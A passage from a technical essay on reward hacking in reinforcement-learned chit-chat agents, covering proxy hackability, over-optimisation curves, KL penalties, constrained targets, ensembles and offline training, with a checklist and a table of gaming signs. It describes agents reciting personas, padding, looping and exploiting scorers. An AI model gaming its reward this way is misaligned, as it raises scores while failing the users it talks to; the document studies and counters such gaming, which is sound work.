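A third cause is text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. One summariser was rewarded for being faithful to the source articles, and more than 90% of its summaries ended up one or two tokens long. The scorer's training data had no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and such a short summary contains too little to contradict the article. Training a translation system to score well on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, raised its score from 63.9 to 65.5 but made its long translations more repetitive. BLEURT's training data contained very few repetitive translations, and it gave them about the same score as the others.

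The scorers for chit-chat agents have similar weaknesses. P² Bot's coherence classifier may treat a mention of the persona as a sign of a real reply. Mesgar and colleagues' NLI classifier was trained on human sentences, which are very different from a reply that repeats "hunting" six times in a row.

### Where the proxy and the true reward disagree

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. They prove that every useful proxy is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. Some useful proxies are not hackable when the set of policies is finite.

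Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable if everything it leaves out is worth no more in total than the least valuable thing it includes.

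P² Bot's reward falls far short of this condition. It doesn't account for repetition between turns, whether the partner has already answered a question, or whether the partner is enjoying the conversation. Together these surely matter more than one extra mention of the persona.

The definition also suggests a practical test, because the checkpoints saved during training are a finite set of policies. Suppose three checkpoints have average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and people rate their conversations 3.0, 3.4 and 3.1. The third checkpoint has a higher reward than the second but a lower rating. If that drop in rating is larger than chance would produce, training between the two raised the reward while making the conversations worse. If the rewards and ratings put every pair of checkpoints in the same order, the reward was a safe guide among these checkpoints, but the next one could still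 be worse.

### A checking procedure

The following steps combine methods from several of these studies.

1. **Plot each score separately.** The total can rise while one of its parts collapses, because under weights like P² Bot's a higher persona score can outweigh a large fall in coherence.
2. **Keep some measures out of the reward.** A second persona classifier is useful if it learned from different data, since otherwise it may make the same mistakes. A developer who uses a measure to choose the weights or the stopping point needs another one for the final test.
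3. **Count habits in whole dialogues.** The most useful counts are questions, persona mentions, repeated phrases and cycles. The test dialogues should be about as long as real ones, not as short as P² Bot's self-play. The counts mean little without the same counts for the supervised agent and for people.
4. **Read transcripts from several checkpoints.** Using the same personas and opening messages each time makes changes easier to notice. The checkpoints should be close together, because Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. It is worth reading the dialogues with the highest rewards as well as a random sample, since gaming should be most common among them.
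5. **Have people talk to the agent.** Zhang and colleagues repeated the set-up they had used to collect PERSONA-CHAT, with the model in place of one of the two workers. They also ran the test with two people, which gives a human score for comparison.

To count cycles, a program has to compare each turn with all of that speaker's earlier turns, because a conversation can repeat without any turn resembling the same speaker's previous one, as in Li and colleagues' exchange about Daniel.

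The table lists the signs of each kind of gaming.

| Behaviour | Score that rewards it | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Generic replies | Fluency | The same few replies turn up in many different conversations |
| Padding and repetition | Fluency | Replies get longer and repeat phrases without adding content |
| Echoing the partner | Coherence | Replies share more words with the partner's last message but answer fewer questions |
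| Reciting the persona | Persona, and coherence if its classifier receives the persona | Persona mentions exceed the human rate, especially after unrelated questions |
| Contradictions that the classifier misses | NLI persona score | People find contradictions in replies that the classifier labelled entailed or neutral |
| Avoiding any personal detail | LLM judge of consistency | Consistency is nearly perfect, but people cannot tell which persona the agent has |
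| Redundant questions | Discounted persona reward | The agent asks for information that the partner has already given |
| Cycles | Any score without a memory of earlier turns | A turn nearly matches one that the same speaker produced several turns ago |
| Exploiting the simulated partner | Discounted persona reward | The reward drops sharply when the agent talks to a different partner |

Song and colleagues reported that 48% of human replies entail a persona sentence, which is a useful reference for how often an agent mentions its persona. An agent whose replies do this 90% of the time is probably reciting its persona, even if each reply looks fine.

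These signs warrant a closer look, but some have innocent explanations. An agent that asks more questions may have become a better listener, for example. People's ratings can help distinguish gaming from real improvement. Saleh and colleagues' agent, which repeated one question, showed that chat length is a poor substitute for those ratings.

### Mesgar and colleagues' evaluation

An evaluation can miss gaming if it measures success in the same way as the reward. Mesgar and colleagues score persona consistency by pairing replies with persona facts, then subtracting the percentage of pairs labelled as contradictions from the percentage labelled as entailments. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 9.32 to 13.06, almost entirely by increasing entailments. But the NLI classifier that assigned the labels also supplied the persona reward, so the result mainly confirms that the agent learned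 what it was trained to do.

The researchers' seven human judges also found more consistent replies and fewer contradictions after reinforcement learning. Their labels did not depend on the classifier, but their instructions defined consistency much as the reward did. A reply that contradicted nothing counted as consistent if it was relevant to at least one persona fact, and as neutral if it was relevant to none.

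Under these instructions, the reply about cooking and two dogs counts as consistent. Leaving out the dogs could make it neutral, even if the answer improved. An agent can therefore get higher consistency scores from the judges, as it can from the classifier, by mentioning its persona more often.

The fall in contradictions is better evidence because an agent cannot produce it just by mentioning more facts, but the fall is small. Seven judges rated 100 dialogues, giving 700 judgements for each agent. They found a contradiction in about 124 of these before reinforcement learning and 98 after. The paper's table of label changes implies that reinforcement learning removed a contradiction in roughly 90 judgements and introduced a new one in nearly 70. With only 100 dialogues, a net difference this small could easily be due to chance.

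After reinforcement learning, the agent brought up its persona more often, but the judges did not find its individual replies any less plausible. Their plausibility ratings averaged 3.33 before training and 3.50 after.

A judge has to read the whole conversation to recognise nagging. Mesgar and colleagues describe the agent trained only on the persona score as nagging and self-centred. Its persona mentioned repairing aircraft, and when asked how it was, it replied "i am fine. i am a mechanic, so i fix airplanes. i fix them." A judge who saw only that reply might well accept it as consistent and fairly natural. But the agent's next two replies also came back to repairing planes, although its partner had asked about hobbies and then just said "sounds cool".

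### The human ratings of P² Bot

Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate a sample of 200 replies on a four-point scale:

| Grade | Meaning | P² Bot | Lost in Conversation | TransferTransfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammatical only | 18.9% | 26.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | Also coherent with the context | 26.3% | 48.7% | 25.3% |
| 3 | Coherent, interesting and informative | 28.6% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
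| 4 | Consistent with the persona | 26.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| | **Average** | **2.62** | **2.02** | **1.96** |

P² Bot's lead over each of the other systems is statistically significant. But persona consistency is the highest form of quality on the rating scale, so an interesting and informative answer that has nothing to do with the persona can get at most a 3. Persona similarly has the largest weight in the reward.

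Merging the top two grades, so that a 4 counts as a 3, reduces P² Bot's lead over Lost in Conversation from 0.60 to 0.37. P² Bot then averages 2.36, compared with 1.99 for Lost in Conversation and 1.91 for TransferTransfo. It also had fewer replies in the lowest grade than either of the others, so its advantage doesn't come only from a scale that favours persona mentions.

Some doubt remains because the description of grade 4 mentions only the persona. One worker could give a 4 to a reply that recites the persona and ignores the question, while another could give it a 1. The workers also rated single replies, so their ratings could not reflect the redundant questions and repeated cycles that the researchers noticed.

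The workers preferred P² Bot's single replies to those of two strong systems of the time. They did not rate P² Bot after supervised training alone, so the ratings don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Comparing the bot before and after reinforcement learning would be a better test of the reward than comparing it with other systems.

Human ratings are still useful despite these faults, because they can overturn a ranking based on automatic measures. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) reports on a competition that used PERSONA-CHAT. The team behind TransferTransfo won the automatic evaluation by a wide margin, but Lost in Conversation won the human one.

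Having people talk to the agent for a whole conversation solves the problem of judging single replies, but the questions they answer afterwards can still favour gaming. Zhang and colleagues asked workers to pick the agent's persona from a pair, which would be very easy if the agent recited its persona in every turn. To catch this, an evaluator could also ask workers whether the agent listened, whether it repeated itself, and whether they would like to continue the conversation.

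### Over-optimisation curves

An agent that eventually games its reward may improve at first, so developers also need to know when the improvement stops. Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of texts. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its output with the large model, calling the result the gold score.

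They express the distance between the trained policy and its starting point as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$. Two formulas fit the gold score, depending on the method. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning with PPO, the formula is

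$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gold score starts at zero in both cases. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers note that the second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, which is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. Because KL divergence is the square of $d$, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

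Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than guessing. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

A growing gap between the proxy and the gold score does not by itself mean that quality is falling. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed around zero. The expected true reward is then

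$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy}] = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{true})}{\text{Var}(\text{true}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})} \times \text{proxy}$$

If the two variances are equal, every point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement but raising it still helps. The gold score in the experiments eventually fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Systematic errors like the ones in Pang and colleagues' experiments could produce such a fall, because training makes the agent give more of the replies that the scorer overrates.

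It is less clear whether more capable agents game their rewards more. Pang and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in areas such as traffic control and blood glucose monitoring, where more capable agents exploited a faulty reward more and earned a lower true reward. But Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues designed their rewards to be faulty, which may explain the difference. Either way, a developer who moves to a larger chit-chat model should repeat the checks.

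### What later work found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a reward does not guarantee that quality will stop falling.

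Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy can usefully move when its proxy learned from a limited number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in true reward then has an upper limit:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. More comparisons raise it very slowly. If $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

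They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the result shows that returns diminish quickly but doesn't settle the exact form. They leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

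The law does not apply directly to P² Bot, because its scorers were not trained on people's preferences between replies. More training pairs would help its coherence classifier recognise the real next utterance, but would not train it to predict which of two replies people prefer.

### Drawing the curve for a chit-chat agent

A developer can draw a similar curve by having people rate several checkpoints and plotting the ratings against the distance from the supervised agent. The KL divergence is easy to estimate from the agent's own replies, by averaging how much more probable each one is under the new policy than under the old:

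$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s) \right]$$

Human ratings are the most expensive part of this check. In Zhang and colleagues' study, consistency ratings for a model without a persona had a standard deviation of 1.45 on a five-point scale. With that much variation and 100 dialogues per checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints' average ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. Reducing it to 0.1, so that a drop of 0.2 points would be distinguishable from chance, would take about 420 dialogues per checkpoint. Automatic counts and transcripts cost much less, so a developer can use them to choose which few checkpoints people should rate.

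## Limiting over-optimisation

Developers can seldom replace a gamed reward with a perfect one, so they usually limit how far training can optimise the faulty one. The most common limit is the KL penalty, which lowers the agent's reward the further its replies move from those of the supervised model it started from.

### What the KL penalty adds to the reward

With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

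$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ R(a) \right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)$ over the agent's replies. Substituting this splits the penalty into two rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[ R(a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s) \right] + \beta\, H(\pi)$$

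The logarithm is a likelihood reward for replies that the supervised model finds probable. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is a bonus for variety.

P² Bot's fluency score resembles the likelihood reward, but it uses GPT's probabilities, ignores the conversation and divides by length. A fluency score does not replace a KL penalty, because it lacks the penalty's other half, the entropy bonus. If the likelihood reward and the entropy bonus are an agent's only rewards, it does best by reproducing the supervised model's whole distribution instead of always giving that model's most likely reply.

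The policy that maximises the full objective has a simple form, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives in a more general version:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{init}}(a \mid s)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{init}}(a' \mid s)\, e^{R(a')/\beta}}$$

Suppose the supervised agent gives three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The third earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The table shows the best policy under the full KL penalty and under only its likelihood term.

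| $\beta$ | KL penalty | Likelihood half only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44, 0.27, 0.29 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.22, 0.40 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93 | 0, 0, 1 |

Without the entropy bonus, the agent always gives the same reply, and $\beta$ only determines which one. When the bonus is included, the third reply gradually becomes more common as the penalty weakens.

The formula also shows that the penalty is much better at preventing gibberish than at restraining bad habits the agent picked up from human conversations. At $\beta = 0.25$, raising a reply's reward by 1 multiplies its odds against other replies by about 55. If the supervised agent repeats "hunting" six times in a row in one reply per billion, such replies remain very rare after that increase. But if it already recites its persona in 20% of replies, the same factor makes it recite in most of them.

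### Conversational rewards with and without the penalty

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the penalty on chit-chat agents in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and an agent's response from people's chats with them. They then trained new agents on these pairs, without letting the agents talk to anyone during training.

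Jaques and colleagues used a composite reward with seven parts, weighted between 0.12 and 0.16. Five depended on how the person reacted: positive sentiment, a change from negative to positive sentiment, the length of the conversation, the number of words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha". Another part was the similarity in meaning between the agent's response and the user's message. The last gave the agent 0.5 for using a question word and 0.5 for using a question mark. They recognised that an agent could easily exploit this part because it does not depend on the person.

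The agents were trained with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every possible next word and favours the word with the highest estimate. The recordings cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies, so many estimates are very unreliable, and the algorithm tends to choose words whose value it has overestimated. The KL penalty keeps the agent near replies that are probable under the supervised model.

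Without the penalty, the agent asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. Its questions included "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the agents wrote plausible sentences. Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the agents for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7:

| Training | Quality | Fluency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
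| Q-learning, KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 |
| Ψ-learning, KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 |
| Ψ-learning, penalty towards an average of several models | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 |

Ψ-learning replaces the maximum over uncertain estimates with a softer average. Agents with a KL penalty had significantly higher total ratings than those without. Some of this improvement may come from correcting Q-learning's overestimates. P² Bot's policy gradient doesn't have that problem, so a KL penalty could help it less.

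The penalty prevented most of the damage that the reward would have caused, but Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that reinforcement learning still did not improve quality ratings over the supervised model. People did react more positively to the trained agents, by the measures used in the reward.

The penalised agents also became more cheerful and polite. One agent's reply to "hey, what's up?" included "i'm so happy that you're not alone", which is fluent and warm but makes little sense as an answer. Such phrases are common enough in human conversation that the penalty barely discourages them, and they probably coincided with positive reactions in the recordings. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in quality to rewards that do not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

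### When a scorer makes extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the agent very close to the supervised model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

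Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally gives a wildly overrated reply. Suppose replies overrated by at least $t$ points make up a share $t^{-3}$ of the supervised agent's output. If the trained agent gives them with probability $1/t$, its average reward rises by about 1. This requires a KL divergence from the supervised agent of about 0.08 at $t = 100$ and only about 0.002 at $t = 10{,}000$. With a light tail, such as a share of $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be 0.94 at $t = 100$ and 1.00 at $t = 10{,}000$, so the agent could no longer get the extra reward while staying so close to the supervised agent.

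Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language-model assistants and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They could not search every sequence, so worse errors remain possible.

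Most scores in chit-chat rewards are safe from this problem because they have an upper limit. P² Bot's persona score has no upper limit, which is another reason to cap it.

However, an upper limit doesn't prevent ordinary gaming. The proof that a KL penalty works for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality. A persona scorer's errors aren't, because it overrates recitals in particular. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. They suggest that a similar dependence between error and quality explains why quality still eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

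### Stopping early

In early stopping, the developer leaves the reward unchanged, saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one that does best on some other measure. Xu and colleagues used early stopping for COSPLAY when F1 began to fall.

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) proposes a curve that makes the choice more systematic. For every limit on perplexity, it shows the highest reward among the checkpoints within that limit:

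$$y(x) = \max_i R_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_i < x$$

Here $R_i$ is the average reward of checkpoint $i$ and $p_i$ is its perplexity on human test dialogues. If three checkpoints have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and perplexities of 15, 17 and 40, a perplexity limit of 20 selects the second checkpoint.

This perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human replies, whereas the fluency score measures how well a language model predicts the agent's replies. An agent that gives the same generic reply everywhere can get an excellent fluency score, but it would predict human replies badly, so its perplexity would soon exceed the limit. The limit is less useful against recitation, because an agent could mention its persona more often with only a slight increase in perplexity.

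Early stopping also cannot help if a run never produces a good agent. Jaques and colleagues used it to choose the best checkpoint for all their agents, including the unpenalised one, which still wrote gibberish.

With a composite reward, there may be no good time to stop training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that each score stops being a useful guide at a different point. If the persona score becomes misleading after 1,000 updates but the coherence score remains useful until 3,000, the developer has to either stop early with an agent that is not coherent enough or continue and get one that recites its persona too much.

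### Holding each score near a useful level

Moskovitz and colleagues limit over-optimisation by giving each score a target instead of maximising it. They tested this on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, with GPT-2 as the agent. Their reward combined METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures word overlap with the human reply, allowing for synonyms. The intent score checks whether the agent's reply has the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information.

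To find the targets, the researchers trained agents on each of the two scores separately, without a KL penalty, and tracked an evaluation score, the average of several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both cases. They call the value of the training score at this peak its proxy point. Because the two training scores are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the combined results and found that the best pair of values differed from the two proxy points.

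The most successful version of their method stays as close as possible to the starting model while holding each score at its target $\theta_k$:

$$\max_\pi\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_k] = \theta_k \text{ for every } k$$

In training, each score has an adjustable weight $\xi_k$, known as a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch, the weight moves in proportion to the gap between the target and the score's recent average:

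$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k + \eta\left( \theta_k - \bar{R}_k \right)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and another function keeps the weight used in training between −1 and 1. If a persona score had a target of 0.5, its weight would rise while the agent averaged 0.3 and fall once it averaged 0.7. The weight can become negative, which rewards the agent for mentioning its persona less, whereas a fixed weight would keep rewarding more mentions.

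This version and one that only required each score to reach its target gave the highest evaluation scores. Ordinary PPO with fixed weights did worse, even though the researchers used as many runs to choose its weights as to find the targets (10). The constrained agent was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A third version, which maximised the scores but tried to keep them below their targets, did less well, probably because training was unstable.

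The targets have to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score level off sooner, while raising them by 10% pushed the agent past the useful range and made its performance worse. Moskovitz and colleagues tried adjusting the targets during a single run, using a search algorithm that periodically checked the evaluation score. This gave good results with much less computation, but they warn that their experiment was an easy case because it had two scores and a small range of sensible targets.

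These experiments used an automatic evaluation score instead of human ratings, so the agent might still have been exploiting faults that the evaluation score shares with the training scores. Finding the targets with human ratings would be expensive, because the method needs ratings on both sides of each peak and the developer must deliberately train some agents too far to get them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the method to a single learned reward model, also finds the target by training without a KL penalty and comparing the scores with those of a gold model.

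*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) sets a target without collecting new ratings. It requires the policy to close 70% of the gap in estimated helpfulness between the starting policy and one that always picks the highest-scoring response. However, the learned scorer defines both ends of the gap, so researchers cannot use the target to find where the scorer becomes misleading.

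Chit-chat developers have a better source of targets because they can measure human conversations. For example, the 48% entailment rate that Song and colleagues found for human replies would be a reasonable target for an agent scored by the same classifier. But the constraint applies to the average over all conversations, so an agent could meet it by reciting its persona at the wrong moments and not mentioning it when asked. The coherence score therefore has to control when the agent mentions its persona.

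Another difficulty is that the weights and the policy keep reacting to each other. With the usual updates, theory guarantees at best that the averages of the weights and policy over training approach the solution, but developers deploy the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to solve this for problems where each secondary objective has a required minimum.

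### Using several scorers, or retraining one

An ensemble scores each reply with several separately trained models and combines their scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. Suppose a reply repeats "hunting" six times, and three NLI classifiers give it entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent trained against the first classifier alone would earn 0.9 for this reply, but one trained against the minimum would earn only 0.1. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the kind of experiment Gao and colleagues designed, with a gold reward model in place of people, and reports that they help.

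Ensembles help only where the scorers disagree. If all three persona classifiers were trained on Dialogue NLI, all three will correctly classify "I have four children" as entailing a persona with four children. The reply is still bad because the partner was talking about the rain, which none of the classifiers takes into account. Adding more persona scorers therefore cannot stop the agent from reciting its persona.

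Jaques and colleagues tried a method similar to an ensemble of scorers that needs less computation. They ran one network five times, each time with different parts randomly switched off, and used the lowest estimate of future reward. Without a KL penalty, the agent's quality rating was 1.85 with this method and 1.87 with a single estimate. This is only indirect evidence about ensembles of scorers, because the five estimates were of future reward and came from the same network, so they probably shared most of their errors. Separately trained scorers should differ more, but each one adds to the computation needed to score every reply, which matters most when the scorer is a large language model.

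Developers can also retrain the scorer on the agent's own recent output. If the agent learns that "hunting hunting hunting" gets a high persona score, they can label such replies as bad and train the scorer to reject them. Song and colleagues' naturalness classifier, which improved both fluency and consistency in their experiments, is similar in that it keeps learning as the agent changes.

That classifier needs no human labels, since it treats everything the agent writes as a negative example. As the agent improves, however, the classifier also learns to reject good replies. Human labels would avoid this, but the developer would need new ones in every round. Retraining also changes the meaning of the reward, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 between rounds may only mean that the classifier has become more lenient. Scoring a fixed set of test replies in every round would reveal such a change.

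### Training on labelled replies

Offline training removes the scorer from the training loop. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) trained Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 on about 42,000 human-written replies. They combined PERSONA-CHAT with the human labels in Dialogue NLI, giving a reply +1 if it entailed a persona sentence and −1 if it contradicted one, and left out neutral replies. The agent never generates replies during training, so it cannot discover gibberish that a classifier overrates.

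Policy gradient normally assumes that the replies come from the agent's own policy. For recorded replies, the update needs a correction factor $w$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[ w\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the unknown distribution that produced the recordings. Shea and Yu compared two approximations. GOLD, an existing method, treats all recorded replies as equally likely under $\pi_b$, so $w$ is the agent's probability of giving the reply. Their new method, VaRMI, sets $w$ to 1 for good replies and to the agent's probability for bad ones. The agent then learns from good replies as in supervised learning, while a contradiction gets less weight as the agent becomes less likely to say it.

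Ninety people, 30 for each system, chatted with an agent for at least seven turns, then saw its persona and rated the conversation out of 5. The table also includes a test in which the agents ranked 31 candidate replies.

| | Before training | GOLD | VaRMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked reply contradicts the real one | 30.6% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Human rating, consistency | 3.67 | 4.30 | 3.97 |
| Human rating, quality | 3.20 | 2.77 | 3.33 |

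Both methods reduced contradictions, whereas online training with Song and colleagues' reward made no significant difference. But several people complained that the GOLD agent ignored what they had said and just talked about its persona, and some found the conversation almost scripted. Raters scored the VaRMI agent higher than the original agent for both consistency and quality, but these gains were significant only after adjusting for differences between raters.

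The GOLD agent came to focus too heavily on its persona even though it had no scorer to exploit. The labels encourage recitation because every reply with a positive reward mentions the persona, and replies that only respond to the partner are left out. In one positive example, the partner talks about chasing cheetahs to stay in shape, and the reply ends with "hunting is one of my favorite hobbies." VaRMI used the same labels with less harm, so the correction factor must also matter. GOLD gives the most weight to good replies that the agent is already likely to produce, which may strengthen its tendency to mention its persona.

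Training on recorded data is not enough to prevent gaming. Jaques and colleagues' agents learned from recordings, but Q-learning estimated rewards for replies that were not in them. Shea and Yu's method only makes recorded human replies more or less probable, so it is much less likely to lead to gibberish.

Its main drawback is that the amount of data is fixed. Once the agent has learned from the 42,000 replies, improving it further requires new dialogues from people or a language model, and the old data cannot correct mistakes that only the agent makes. Online PPO beat an offline method in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments, but the judge that supplied PPO's reward also scored the results.

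### How a patch moves the gaming

Developers can also add a rule against each kind of gaming they find, but the agent may then shift to the nearest behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. Li and colleagues penalised similarity between an agent's consecutive turns, and their agents fell into longer cycles in which no turn resembled the same agent's previous one.

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) uses a broader rule. A reply gets zero if any sentence in it is too similar to any sentence in the character's earlier replies. Each sentence is split into overlapping pairs of adjacent text characters, and similarity is the number of distinct pairs two sentences share divided by the number of distinct pairs in both together. A similarity above 0.4 counts as repetition. This should catch a cycle of any length, as long as the wording stays about the same.

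The rule can still miss paraphrases. "What is your name?" and "What are you called?" share only 5 of their 23 distinct pairs of adjacent letters, a similarity of 0.22, so an agent could keep asking for a name by rewording the question. The rule also exempts sentences shorter than five characters, which in Chinese is long enough to ask how old someone is. And it penalises some good replies, such as repeating an earlier sentence when the partner forgets the character's name and asks again.

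The full reward is the minimum of three pass-or-fail checks, for repetition, formatting and length. A reply earns 1 if it passes all three and 0 otherwise, so an agent cannot make up for repetition with perfect formatting. The models train with GRPO, so once every reply in a group passes, none has an advantage over the others and the reward stops driving further optimisation on that group.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the diversity score on the lab's own benchmark from 85.23 to 94.92 out of 100, and the length score from 81.76 to 98.50. These scores measure much the same things as the reward. Consistency with the character, which the reward did not include, barely changed, from 86.21 to 86.02, so the rules seem to have corrected the bad habits without reducing it. Memory consistency fell from 82.41 to 80.50, and from 73.23 to 67.50 in a smaller model. The rule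 against repeating earlier statements might have contributed, but memory scores varied so much between runs on a related test that the falls could be due to chance.

The length check allows up to 100 characters of speech but does not count descriptions of the character's actions, so a model could pad those instead.

A pass-or-fail check for the persona would be harder to design. Requiring every reply to mention the persona would force the agent to recite it. If replies only had to avoid contradicting the persona, the agent could pass by saying nothing about itself, as it can with Abdulhai and colleagues' judge. Requiring a few mentions per conversation would discourage both extremes, but the agent could still recite the required number of facts in its first reply.
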